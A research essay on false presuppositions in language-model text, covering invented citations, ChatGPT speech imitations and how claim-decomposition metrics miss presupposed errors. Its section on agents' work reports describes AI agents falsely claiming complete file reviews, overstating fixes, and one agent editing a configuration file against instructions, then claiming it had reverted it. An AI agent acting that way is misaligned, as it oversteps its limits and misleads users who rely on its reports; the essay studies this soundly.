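The researchers then stated a different current year in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. When asked for the current year, a small OLMo 2 model that they had trained with such prompts answered correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tense matched the new year for only 1.7%. Among newer models, Qwen3.5 27B always stated the right year and matched the tense for 53.3% of target years. The 9B version also always stated the right year, but matched the tense for only 1.1%.

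A chatbot that knows today's date may therefore still write "In 2025 there will be a federal election in Germany" after the election has taken place. This sentence presupposes that the election is still to come, since the question "Will there be a federal election in Germany in 2025?" also suggests this. But the experiment exaggerates the risk in ordinary use, because its target years ran from 1900 to 2250 and only an exact match counted as a success. A chatbot usually has to adjust by only a year or two.

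### Invented papers and court cases

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* relied on court rulings that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A lawyer who writes about what the court held in *Varghese* asserts something about the ruling and presupposes that the ruling exists.

Invented academic references are easier to count. Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. As *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist. Many combined a real author with a made-up title. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a later benchmark of 13 models as the most comprehensive. That benchmark covered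 375,000 citations in 40 fields and found fabrication rates between 14% and 95%.

Asking the model again is a poor way to check whether a reference is real. In one test, ChatGPT returned the same invented titles with different years and database numbers. A user who noticed only the repeated titles might take them as confirmation.

Invented references also get past experts. An audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences found invented references in 0.28% of papers from 2024 and 2.59% of those from 2025. According to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), the company GPTZero found 50 submissions to a machine-learning conference with at least one invented citation that the reviewers hadn't flagged. This fits the evidence that readers overlook background errors, but many reviewers may never look up references.

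An annotator should distinguish a paper that doesn't exist from a real paper cited with the wrong details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) draws this distinction and cites an analysis of 100 faulty citations in papers from another conference, which found that 66 were wholly invented. If a model writes "the 2019 study by Walters and Wilder", the year is wrong but the study exists, so the annotator can correct the date and then judge what the sentence claims about the study. If a model cites a study that doesn't exist, the annotator should record one presupposed error and give no verdict on the claim, as with Curie's wartime move.

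These figures count entries in reference lists, so they don't measure the rate of false presuppositions. A text may discuss one invented paper in five sentences and never discuss another. A sentence that cites an invented paper may also assert that the paper exists rather than presuppose it. "A 2019 study found that..." does this, because "a" normally introduces the study as new information, whereas "the 2019 study found that..." presupposes that the study exists.

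### Work an agent did not do

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands and editing files. When it finishes, it usually writes a report, which may be all the user reads. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent changed a configuration file against instructions, then falsely told the developer that it had reverted the change.

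Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured such claims by asking agents built on 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files. The logs showed which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

| What the report conveyed | Share of incomplete reviews |
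|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

Most of the false claims that Smyth and colleagues quote are plain assertions, such as "I read all ~100 files across every stack", from an agent that had opened 78. The closest to a presupposition comes from the same report: "Full read of all ~100 Terraform files" (Terraform files describe a company's cloud systems). This is still an assertion because it stands alone as a statement of scope. If the agent had written "My full read of the Terraform files found no disabled alarms", it would have presupposed the full read.

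The experiment encouraged assertions by prompting agents to report how they had scoped the review. When a user asks only whether the software is ready to release, an agent has less reason to state separately what it read, and a phrase like "after reviewing all the modules" becomes more natural. I therefore expect more presupposed claims in everyday reports, but nobody has tested this.

Some of the reports mislead by implicature instead. One agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. Smyth and colleagues classed this as leaving the gap unmentioned.

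It is less clear how they would class "After reading all 221 modules, I found three problems". Their judge, another language model, had to decide whether a report explicitly claimed to have read the files in full, and a presupposition might or might not count as an explicit claim. The judge assessed each incomplete review eight times, and its verdicts varied for only 69 of 774 reviews. For 43 of these, it sometimes found a false claim of full coverage and sometimes an unmentioned gap.

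Coding agents in real use overstate their success more often than they invent actions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, for example by calling a fix complete when it wasn't. Only 13 claims (3.8%) misreported whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. If users challenge presupposed claims less often than asserted ones, presupposed claims will be underrepresented in this sample.

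Yang and colleagues also checked a random sample of 435 work reports, chosen without regard to users' complaints, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They didn't record whether the reports asserted or presupposed these claims.

An error asserted in one report can become a presupposition in the next. One agent told its user that a fix was "already on that PR", meaning a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for approval. But the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent made the fix. An agent that later resumes the work from this report might write "Now that the pull request includes the fix, I'll close the issue". A checker who reads only the second report won't find the false claim asserted in any sentence.

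Research agents make a related mistake with numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates numbers that no experiment produced from real results that a paper attributes to the wrong experiment, metric or run. "The 91% accuracy in the second experiment shows that the method works" would presuppose a falsehood in either case, but a checker who only searches the logs for "91%" will catch only the invented number.

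### Presuppositions in imitation speeches

Only two studies appear to have counted presuppositions in text written by a model, both by the same research group and both about political persuasion. The more recent, *ChatGPT for President!* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025), compared eight real speeches with eight imitations by ChatGPT-4. The real speeches were two each by Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, in French, and Elly Schlein and Giorgia Meloni, in Italian. In February 2024 the researchers told ChatGPT to imagine being the politician at a rally, gave it the opening lines of the real speech, and asked it to continue for about 4,000 characters on immigration or the European Union.

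The researchers counted only presuppositions they judged potentially manipulative, meaning the speaker uses them to convey questionable or possibly false content. Each one also had to criticise someone, praise someone or take a stance. For example, ChatGPT's version of Le Pen spoke of "the continuation of an immigration policy that is out of control", which presupposes that the policy has already been out of control. Two of the researchers listed such cases separately, discussed those that only one of them had found, and discarded any they couldn't agree on. The analysis covers 278 presuppositions.

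Relative to their length, ChatGPT's texts contained more of these presuppositions than the real speeches. Change-of-state verbs and "the" phrases triggered over 80% of them in ChatGPT's texts and about 65% in the politicians'. ChatGPT relied more on the verbs, and the politicians more on "the" phrases. The politicians often used "the" phrases to criticise opponents, whereas ChatGPT mostly used presuppositions to take a stance. Garassino and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training discourages hostile language and so makes critical "the" phrases rarer, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training data.

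They also counted six verbs or verb phrases, including "defend", "protect", "build" and "reinforce", wherever these conveyed a loaded presupposition.

| Politician | ChatGPT's imitations | Real speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Le Pen | 11 | 2 |
| Macron | 13 | 10 |
| Meloni | 10 | 4 |
| Schlein | 17 | 2 |
| **Total** | **51** | **18** |

The imitations are only about two thirds as long in total as the real speeches, so ChatGPT used these verbs about four times as often. It also repeated itself. Its versions of Le Pen, Macron and Schlein all wanted to "build" a Europe, with different adjectives to suit their politics.

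Whether these verbs should count is debatable. "We must build a Europe that listens" arguably presupposes that Europe doesn't listen yet, and the suggestion remains in "If we build a Europe that listens, people will vote". "Defend" is a weaker case, because defending something doesn't change its state, and in "defend our values" the word "our" presupposes that the values exist. Excluding the six verbs would remove 51 presuppositions from ChatGPT's count and 18 from the politicians', so ChatGPT's higher overall frequency may depend on including them.

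The annotators agreed well on the type of trigger, with Cohen's kappa between 0.82 and 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement on the purpose of each presupposition was lower, between 0.43 and 0.78. The researchers didn't calculate agreement on the first step, deciding what counted as a loaded presupposition, although any claim about frequency depends on it.

The sample is also only 16 texts, from a model that is now old. The prompt asked for a rally speech and supplied a politician's own opening, so we should expect the output to sound like a politician's. The group's earlier study found a similar pattern with ChatGPT-3.5, which makes it less likely that the result is due to chance but doesn't show that it holds for encyclopedic or technical answers.

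A loaded presupposition isn't necessarily false. A fact-checker can determine whether Curie won a third Nobel Prize, but not whether Europe "listens". The study shows that a model asked to persuade can write text full of presuppositions. It doesn't show how many of them are false.

### What a study of the error rate would need

No published study appears to have measured how often models introduce false presuppositions in free text. The research on presuppositions that Sathyanathan and colleagues review is about users' questions.

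Such a study should start from a random sample of real requests that contain no false presupposition and call for an answer of at least a few paragraphs. It should sample biographies, explanations, literature reviews and agents' work reports separately, because their errors probably differ. It should give each model the same requests and record the date of every answer, so that annotators can judge whether present-tense claims were true at the time.

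The sample size depends on the error rate, which is unknown. Suppose that 2% of presuppositions are false and the researchers want a 95% margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. If the presuppositions were independent, they would need

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.004² ≈ 4,700.

Errors cluster within answers, since a model that is wrong about someone's career may get several details wrong at once. If each answer has m presuppositions and their errors have a correlation of ρ, researchers must multiply n, the number of presuppositions needed if errors were independent, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 25 and ρ is 0.05, they need about 10,400 presuppositions, or just over 400 answers per model. These inputs are guesses, which a pilot study should replace with estimates.

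Two annotators should independently write out every presupposition, grade it as firm or weak, and report how often they found the same ones. They should do the same for assertions. Other people should then check the statements against evidence, without knowing which were presupposed, and mark each as true, false or unresolved. Comparing the two error rates would show whether models are wrong more often in what they presuppose than in what they assert.

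The percentage of presuppositions that are false could mislead on its own, because many presuppositions are trivially true. "The capital of France" presupposes that France has a capital, and a text full of such phrases will have a low error rate even if it also contains several serious errors. The researchers should also report the number of false presuppositions per answer and per thousand words. They should mark any that only repeat an earlier assertion.

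Yang and colleagues' sample of work reports is a useful example to follow. They drew 500 coding sessions at random, took at most one report from each, and left a claim unresolved when the records couldn't settle it. But one author labelled the claims and another verified the labels, and someone who has seen a label may be inclined to accept it. According to *Beyond fabrication*, which came out a month earlier, no known study had checked verdicts on agents' reports claim by claim against blinded human labels.

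For agents' reports, the annotators would also need the full logs, because they can't tell from "After rerunning the tests, I merged the change" alone whether the agent reran the tests.

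## What claim-decomposition metrics do with a presupposed error

Counting false presuppositions by hand is too slow for routine evaluation. Researchers who score long answers for accuracy mostly use software that splits a text into short claims, checks each claim against evidence and reports the share that the evidence supports. The splitting step is called claim decomposition, and a score computed this way is called a decompose-then-verify metric. Such a metric can penalise a presupposed error only if the error is in one of the claims checked.

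How a claim-decomposition metric handles a presupposed error depends largely on the sentence. "After Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, she directed a laboratory" both presupposes and entails the third prize, so a decomposer that lists everything the sentence entails will list the prize. "She did not regret moving to the United States" is harder because it presupposes the move without clearly entailing it. A decomposer that extracts what the text states may miss the move, or a later filter may delete it.

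### From text to score

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, the model for most later metrics, in 2023. They designed it for biographies. With the steps that its successors added, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A language model splits each sentence into short claims, which many papers call atomic facts.
2. A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". Researchers call this decontextualisation.
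3. A search finds passages on Wikipedia or the web that bear on the claim.
4. A model decides whether those passages support the claim.
5. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, set out the usual formulas. If A is the set of claims extracted from a response and S is the number of them that the evidence supports, factual precision is

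P = S / |A|.

FActScore is this share, averaged over responses. A model could get full marks by making one safe claim, so Jerry Wei and colleagues added a measure of recall in SAFE, a 2024 metric that checks claims with Google Search. If K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, then

R = min(S / K, 1) and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

with F1@K equal to 0 when S is 0. In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, a short biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty yields 14 claims, 6 of them supported. With K = 7, precision is 0.43, recall is 0.86 and F1@K is 0.57.

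When S is no greater than K, the last formula simplifies to 2S / (|A| + K). Each unsupported claim adds 1 to the denominator and lowers the score. A false presupposition that the decomposer never lists adds nothing, so the score is the same as if the text had been accurate.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the method to texts that mix facts with advice, opinion or fiction. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and checks each one against up to ten Google results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopts it as the main metric and uses GPT-5 to extract and check the claims. The two papers' F1@K scores aren't directly comparable, because Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from the responses in a domain, while *Only Say What You Know* sets it to the median number of supported claims.

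The verification step suits presupposed errors fairly well. When people labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found that the search results supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8% and left the rest undecided. VeriScore therefore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported. Few web pages deny that Curie emigrated during the First World War, but VeriScore can still count the claim as unsupported if the decomposer lists it. The drawback is that an unsupported claim may still be true.

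### What the instructions ask for

The term "atomic fact" gives a decomposer little guidance. *Molecular Facts* (2024) points out that recent work seldom defines it rigorously in terms of meaning. FActScore's instruction is "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts", followed by worked examples. The instruction leaves open whether a presupposed fact counts.

The worked examples in the prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tried FActScore's instruction and a longer one with the same examples, and both produced identical claims for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. They then wrote new examples based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic fact gives a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form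 Answer Verification* (2024) uses a similar definition.

Russell also held that anyone who says "The king of France is bald" claims, among other things, that France has a king. But Wanner and colleagues don't count existence as a property, so their method wouldn't list that claim. They note that a sentence calling Allan Pinkerton a detective has the same form as one calling Sherlock Holmes a detective, and nothing in either shows that only Pinkerton existed.

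A metric can still catch an invented entity when the decomposer leaves out the claim that it exists. If a text says that the ruling in the invented case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* helped passengers, a decomposer won't list "There was such a ruling", but it will list "The ruling helped passengers", and a careful search will find no support for that.

The worked examples also contain many presuppositions that go beyond the existence of something. Wanner and colleagues extract "Trump has immigration policies" from a sentence calling a man "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", and "NASA selected a third group of astronauts" from "Collins became one of the third group of astronauts selected by NASA". A model that copied this pattern would turn "her third Nobel Prize" into "Marie Curie won a third Nobel Prize", which is the claim a checker needs. But they don't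 extract what "also" presupposes in a sentence saying that a man "also serves as an ambassador" for a charity. They list his role and the fact that the organization is a charity, but not that he does anything else.

Any decomposer has to stop splitting claims at some point, but Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, see no clear endpoint and so don't judge decomposers by how finely they split. Their example is "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits naturally into one claim for each state but could also yield "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". "List every presupposition" therefore isn't a workable instruction. Nearly every name presupposes that the thing it names exists, and a list of such claims would make the few worth checking hard to find.

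Metropolitansky and Larson's own extractor, Claimify, first selects sentences with checkable content, then resolves ambiguities and finally splits the sentences into claims. Under its selection instructions, "The partnership between Company X and Company Y illustrates the power of innovation" becomes "There is a partnership between Company X and Company Y". This removes the main claim, because it is an opinion, and keeps the presupposition.

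A presupposition is less likely to become a separate claim when the main claim is also checkable. One of Claimify's worked examples is about trade between the United States and China, which is said to "have mostly suffered since the introduction of" tariffs, quotas and similar barriers. The model answer has three claims, one for each kind of barrier. Each repeats the quoted phrase, and none states only that somebody introduced tariffs. By analogy, Claimify would probably leave Curie's third prize inside a claim about her laboratory.

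Claimify's treatment of factive verbs can also hide errors. Metropolitansky and Larson want claims to keep track of who said or found something, so that "John highlights that..." doesn't become a plain statement of what John highlights. That is right for "highlights", but they apply the same rule to "found". They also reject extracting "Light always travels at a constant speed" from a sentence about "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed", because they consider this Einstein's view. But people can recognise only what is true, so the writer is committed to it too. Under this rule, "Few people realise that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon" would yield a claim about what people realise, and nobody would check whether astronauts can see the wall.

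VeriScore keeps some background inside its claims because Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one event or state together with the modifiers needed to identify it, including temporal and relative clauses. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, uses the same definition. The first Curie sentence could therefore become a single claim, that she directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute in Paris after winning her third Nobel Prize. Every part of a claim needs support, so this one should fail. The metric would then penalise the error but give no credit for the laboratory, which was real.

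It also relies on the verifier to notice one wrong word in a long claim when most of the search results will be about the laboratory. Long, complex claims were one reason human annotators disagreed in Song and colleagues' study.

FactReasoner has the strictest wording: a claim "must not include any information beyond what is explicitly stated" in the paragraph. The "after" clause spells out the third prize, so a model might well treat it as explicit. The same rule is a good reason to leave out "Curie moved to the United States", since the text mentions "moving" only as something she didn't regret. FactReasoner's main innovation is a later step that weighs conflicting evidence by calculating the probability that each claim is true. Marinescu and colleagues compared it with other metrics on the same lists of claims, so their results show how well it judges claims but not what the lists left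 out.

The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) cover presuppositions most readily. They include a "Buried Fact" rule for sentences that mix opinion with fact, and a catch-all for any claim that "implies a specific, checkable state of the world". A presupposition fits that description even if the writer didn't assert it.

The table shows where each method would probably put the third prize when given the first Curie sentence. These are predictions based on the instructions and worked examples, not actual output.

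| Method | Where the third prize would probably appear |
|---|---|
| FActScore | In a claim of its own |
| Wanner and colleagues' Russell-based method | In a claim of its own |
| VeriScore | Inside the claim about the laboratory, and perhaps also on its own |
| Claimify | Inside the claim about the laboratory |
| FactReasoner | In a claim of its own, if the model treats an "after" clause as explicit |
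| *TriQua* | In a claim of its own |

### Negation, questions and conditionals

The worked examples give a model little help with negated sentences. The 21 example sentences that Wanner and colleagues reprint from FActScore are all plain affirmative statements. FactReasoner's examples include one negated sentence, which says that Brazil's president Lula did not learn to read until he was ten. The example's answer copies this sentence whole, without a separate claim that he did learn to read. A model that followed this example would turn the second Curie sentence into the single claim "Marie Curie did not regret moving to the United States during the First World War."

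Questions may never reach the decomposer. Factcheck-GPT, one of the systems that Metropolitansky and Larson compare with Claimify, classifies questions as non-claims. Metropolitansky and Larson also removed sentences that weren't statements before measuring how well extractors did. A heading such as "Why did Marie Curie move to the United States?" would then go unchecked, although readers could easily accept its false presupposition that she moved there.

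Conditionals and modals have a similar problem. Song and colleagues tell the model to ignore hypotheticals, including anything with "would be" or a subjunctive. In one of their examples, a writer says of the basketball player Kevin Garnett, "When he said 'you can't get your youth back,' he meant it", and then speculates about how NBA history might have gone if Garnett had been able to play elsewhere. The sample answer contains only the claim that Garnett said those words. It keeps the presupposed content of the "when" clause but drops the counterfactual's suggestion that Garnett couldn't play elsewhere.

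Claimify's selection instructions tell the model to reject "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as unverifiable. The model is also told to reject sentences about a lack of information, such as one saying that a dataset doesn't cover some topic. Both rules are sensible for the examples given, but a model could apply them to "Curie may have regretted moving to the United States" or "Nobody knows why Curie moved to the United States". If it discarded either sentence, it would also discard the false presupposition that Curie moved there.

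Even when a decomposer lists a presupposition, a filter may remove it. Language models sometimes add claims that the text never made, and it would be unfair to blame the writer for them, so Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting every claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Metropolitansky and Larson test for entailment, meaning that the claim must be true if the source text is true.

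For the first Curie sentence, this filter is harmless, because she can't have done something after winning a third prize without winning one. The other cases depend on how the filter treats presuppositions:

- "Curie did not regret moving to the United States" entails the move if the "not" applies only to the regret, but not on Russell's wider reading, so a strict filter could delete "Curie moved to the United States".
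- "Did Curie regret moving to the United States?" is neither true nor false, so the definition of entailment doesn't apply to it. A filter that demands entailment has no basis for keeping the move.
- "If Newton lived in Cambridge, his wife left no letters" strictly presupposes, on the theory behind the proviso problem, only that he had a wife if he lived in Cambridge. A filter built on that theory would delete "Newton had a wife", although most readers would infer it.

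In the biographies that Wanner and colleagues studied, filtering removed an average of only 1.2 of the 43.5 claims that their Russell-based method found per biography. They didn't report how many of the removed claims were presuppositions, so the low rate doesn't show that the filter keeps presuppositions.

A test of completeness has the opposite weakness. *DecMetrics* (2025) merges the extracted claims and uses a model to estimate how likely they are to support the original sentence. If the decomposer leaves out the third prize, the remaining claims don't entail the first Curie sentence, so the completeness score should fall. But if the decomposer copies "Curie did not regret moving to the United States" whole, the copy fully supports the original, and the list looks complete even though nobody will check the move separately.

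### One error in several claims

Decontextualisation, which rewrites each extracted claim to add context, can spread a false presupposition. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a text that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. A decomposer extracts the true claim "He was a director", but decontextualisation can turn it into the false claim "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". Similarly, a rewriter that replaced "she" with "Marie Curie, who won three Nobel Prizes" could insert the false number into every claim about her. A strict verifier would then fail all of those claims, counting one mistake many times, while a lenient one might pass them all because the main part of each was true.

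True context, by contrast, can be credited several times. When Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze tried three ways of adding context to the claims, the average FActScore for one set of biographies rose from 33.0% to between 44.6% and 47.7%. Some of this increase may be legitimate, since a search engine can find more with "Liam Neeson" than with "he". But they warn that repeating the same context across claims can inflate the score.

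DnDScore gives the verifier both the short claim and the version with context, but asks it to judge only the short claim. A false description of Curie in the context should then no longer make the verifier reject the claim about her laboratory. This is close to the policy of recording assertions and presuppositions separately, but only if the decomposer also lists the third prize as a short claim. Otherwise the false number serves as context for other claims and never gets a verdict.

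The user's question can be another source of false context. When scoring answers to questions, Song and colleagues always give VeriScore's extractor the question too, because writers often take information in it for granted. If the question mentions Curie's third Nobel Prize and the reply is only "She directed a laboratory at the Radium Institute", the extractor might take the time frame from the question and produce a claim that mentions the third prize. The metric would then detect the false premise that the reply presupposes without stating.

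Claimify also shows its extractor the question, and puts information taken from context in square brackets. A claim might read "Marie Curie directed a laboratory [after her third Nobel Prize]", so a human reviewer could see that the false part came from context. *TriQua* allows the extractor to build a claim from the question only when the answer is a short phrase, such as a name.

### One error among many true claims

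Factual precision gives every claim the same weight, however trivial. In examples from Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, decomposers list "Schindler's List is a film" and even "The time period of the mid-1990s refers to the years around 1995". If one of |A| claims is false instead of true, precision falls by 1/|A|, so adding trivial claims like these reduces the penalty for each error.

One false presupposition has little effect on the score of a long text. Wanner and colleagues found that FActScore's decomposer extracted an average of 57.9 claims from a biography by GPT-4, while their own extracted 77.7. One false presupposition would therefore lower precision by about 1.7 percentage points with the first decomposer and 1.3 with the second. The average score for the same GPT-4 biographies ranged from 51.1% to 56.1% across decomposers that prompt a language model. Someone comparing scores from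 two different decomposers could easily mistake that difference for a difference in accuracy, and could not detect a single presupposed error.

A presupposed error lowers the average score as little as an asserted one, but it affects the score only if the metric extracts it as a claim. Evaluators who care about serious mistakes should read the list of unsupported claims instead of relying on the average.

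### Scoring the Curie passage

The invented Curie passage shows how much depends on extraction. Its three sentences say that she directed a laboratory after her third Nobel Prize, that she did not regret her wartime move to the United States, and that her daughter Irène won a Nobel Prize too, in 1935. This is one way to split it up:

| | Claim | How the passage conveys it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
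| 1 | Marie Curie directed a laboratory. | Asserted | True |
| 2 | The laboratory was at the Radium Institute. | Asserted | True |
| 3 | The laboratory was in Paris. | Asserted | True |
| 4 | The Radium Institute was in Paris. | Asserted | True |
| 5 | Irène won a Nobel Prize. | Asserted | True |
| 6 | Irène won it in 1935. | Asserted | True |
| 7 | Marie Curie won at least three Nobel Prizes. | Presupposed ("after", "her third") | **False** |
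| 8 | Marie Curie moved to the United States during the First World War. | Presupposed ("regret") | **False** |
| 9 | Irène was Marie Curie's daughter. | Presupposed ("her daughter") | True |

Claims 3 and 4 overlap, but so do claims in published decompositions. Wanner and colleagues, for example, split a sentence about an actor's birthplace into the claims that he was born in Gongju, that he was born in South Korea, and that Gongju is in South Korea.

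The next table gives the passage's F1@K under three extraction policies and two values of K, assuming that the verifier makes no mistakes.

| Claims extracted | Supported | Precision | F1@K, K = 6 | F1@K, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions only (1–6) | 6 of 6 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Assertions and the "after" clause (1–7) | 6 of 7 | 86% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Assertions and presuppositions (1–9) | 7 of 9 | 78% | 0.88 | 0.78 |

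The first policy gives perfect precision to a passage in which two of the three sentences presuppose something false. The third policy finds both errors, but precision is still fairly high. With K = 9, the third policy gives a higher F1@K than the second because it finds one more true claim, even though it also finds one more error.

A decomposer that keeps modifiers inside claims, as VeriScore does, could produce a much lower score. If it extracted one claim from the first sentence and one from the last, the first claim would fail because of the third prize and the other would pass, giving a precision of 50%. The same text can therefore score anywhere from 50% to 100% even if the verifier makes no mistakes.

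I left out two claims that a decomposer might list. The first is that somebody else won a Nobel Prize, which "too" presupposes. It overlaps with claim 7, and adding it to the full list would make the result 8 of 10. The second is "Marie Curie did not regret moving to the United States", which should get no verdict.

An automatic verifier may still give that second claim a verdict. If it passes the claim on the grounds that someone who never moved can't have regretted moving, a false sentence gets credit. If it fails the claim because it finds no supporting evidence, the score is more accurate, but the verdict may mislead an editor. Seeing only that "She did not regret moving" is unsupported, the editor might remove the "not" and leave the false implication that she moved.

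### Testing the metrics with matched pairs

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of these metrics on presupposed errors. The closest is Metropolitansky and Larson's test of coverage, which used answers from a set of 396 written by Microsoft Copilot. A language model first listed every piece of information in each sentence. It was meant to include subtle ones, such as the information in "experts like John" that John is an expert. A model was then prompted to judge whether the extracted claims covered each piece. VeriScore covered 56.1% of the checkable pieces, SAFE 87.4%, Claimify 87.6% and the extractor from the DnDScore paper 92.2%.

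These figures show that extractors differ greatly in what they leave out, but not whether they omit presuppositions more often than assertions, because the researchers didn't separate the two. The test also counts a piece of information as covered if the claims strongly imply it. By that standard, a claim that Curie directed a laboratory after her third Nobel Prize covers the third prize, even though no claim states it separately.

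A better test would use matched pairs, in which one text asserts a falsehood and the other presupposes it. The sentences below are inventions.

| Type of sentence | Asserts the falsehood | Presupposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes. She later directed a laboratory. | After Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, she directed a laboratory. |
| Negated | Marie Curie moved to the United States in 1915. She did not regret it. | Marie Curie did not regret moving to the United States in 1915. |
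| Question | Marie Curie moved to the United States in 1915. Did she regret it? | Did Marie Curie regret moving to the United States in 1915? |
| Conditional | Marie Curie moved to the United States in 1915. If she regretted it, she never said so. | If Marie Curie regretted moving to the United States in 1915, she never said so. |

Each text also needs a true version with similar wording. For the first row, the true versions would say that Curie won two prizes and refer to her second prize. For the other rows, they would give 1891, the correct year, for her move to Paris. Comparing the versions shows whether a metric's result depends on the falsehood or only on the wording. Without this comparison, a verifier that rejects most long claims, for example, would seem good at catching presupposed errors.

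Researchers should put each text into the same accurate paragraph and make sure that no other sentence mentions the disputed fact. They can then measure how much the falsehood costs in each form:

- d(assert) = score of the true asserting text − score of the false asserting text
- d(presuppose) = score of the true presupposing text − score of the false presupposing text

If a metric misses presupposed errors completely, d(presuppose) will be zero. If it treats the two forms alike, both will lower the score equally. A metric that keeps modifiers inside its claims may penalise the presupposed version more. On the first row alone, it might extract two claims from the asserting text and fail one, which lowers the score by 50 points. From the presupposing text, it might extract a single claim and fail it, which lowers the score by 100.

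Scores alone would therefore be hard to interpret, so researchers should also label each list of claims by whether the falsehood has its own claim, appears only inside a larger claim, or is missing. Running the test with and without decontextualisation and the entailment filter would show which step loses it.

Researchers should test the verifier on its own by giving it each falsehood as a plain statement, such as "Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes", along with the evidence the metric would normally retrieve. If the verifier accepts the statement, they can't use that item to test extraction and should analyse it separately.

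The test needn't be large. Suppose that a metric catches 20% of falsehoods only when a text asserts them and 5% only when a text presupposes them, and that the two forms have the same result for the rest. With b = 0.20 and c = 0.05, the usual formula for paired yes-or-no results gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)² ≈ 85.

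That is 85 pairs for each type of sentence, or 340 for all four. Each pair should use a different falsehood, because 85 variations on Curie's prizes would mostly show how well the metric handles claims about those prizes. The pairs should also cover a range of triggers, since the worked examples give a decomposer a pattern to copy for "third" but none for "also".

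## Extracting presuppositions automatically and checking them

An evaluator can adapt a factuality metric to presupposed errors by having it check two lists of claims, one of what the text asserts and one of what it presupposes. For the invented Curie passage, the extra work would go like this:

1. A model lists the presuppositions of each sentence. From "She did not regret moving to the United States during the First World War" it should get "Marie Curie moved to the United States during the First World War".
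2. A filter removes trivial entries, such as "Paris exists", and merges duplicates.
3. A verifier checks each remaining entry against evidence.
4. The report gives a separate result for each list. All six assertions in the passage are true, but only one of the three main presuppositions is, namely that Irène was Curie's daughter.

No published study seems to have run this whole procedure on long answers written by models. Researchers have tested parts of it on questions, human-written claims and constructed sentences.

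### Can models recognise a presupposition?

In most tests, a model receives a sentence and a candidate presupposition and has to classify whether the candidate follows from the sentence. This is easier than listing presuppositions from scratch, because the researchers have already found the candidate.

Jeretic and colleagues published ImpPres, an early test of this kind, in 2020. According to the CONFER paper by Azin and colleagues, the language model BERT recognised some presuppositions, but models often failed to generalise beyond particular triggers. In 2022 Kabbara and Cheung altered the ImpPres items and concluded that models relied on surface cues in the wording.

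*Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments* (Atwell, Simons and Alikhani, 2025) compared six open models with human annotators on three sets of English sentences. In one set, people had rated how certain a speaker was that an embedded clause was true, such as "he left" in "She knows that he left". Given a few worked examples and the surrounding text, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the clauses much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect).

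Agreement was much lower on NOPE, a collection of naturally occurring sentences with ten kinds of trigger. The best model, Mixtral, had a macro F1 score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect and the three possible labels (the candidate follows, is contradicted, or neither) have equal weight. It scored 0.71 on comparatives and 0.58 on verbs that take a clause, but 0.40 on clefts and 0.34 on verbs with "re-". Filtering a list with such a model would therefore remove some kinds of presupposed error more often than others.

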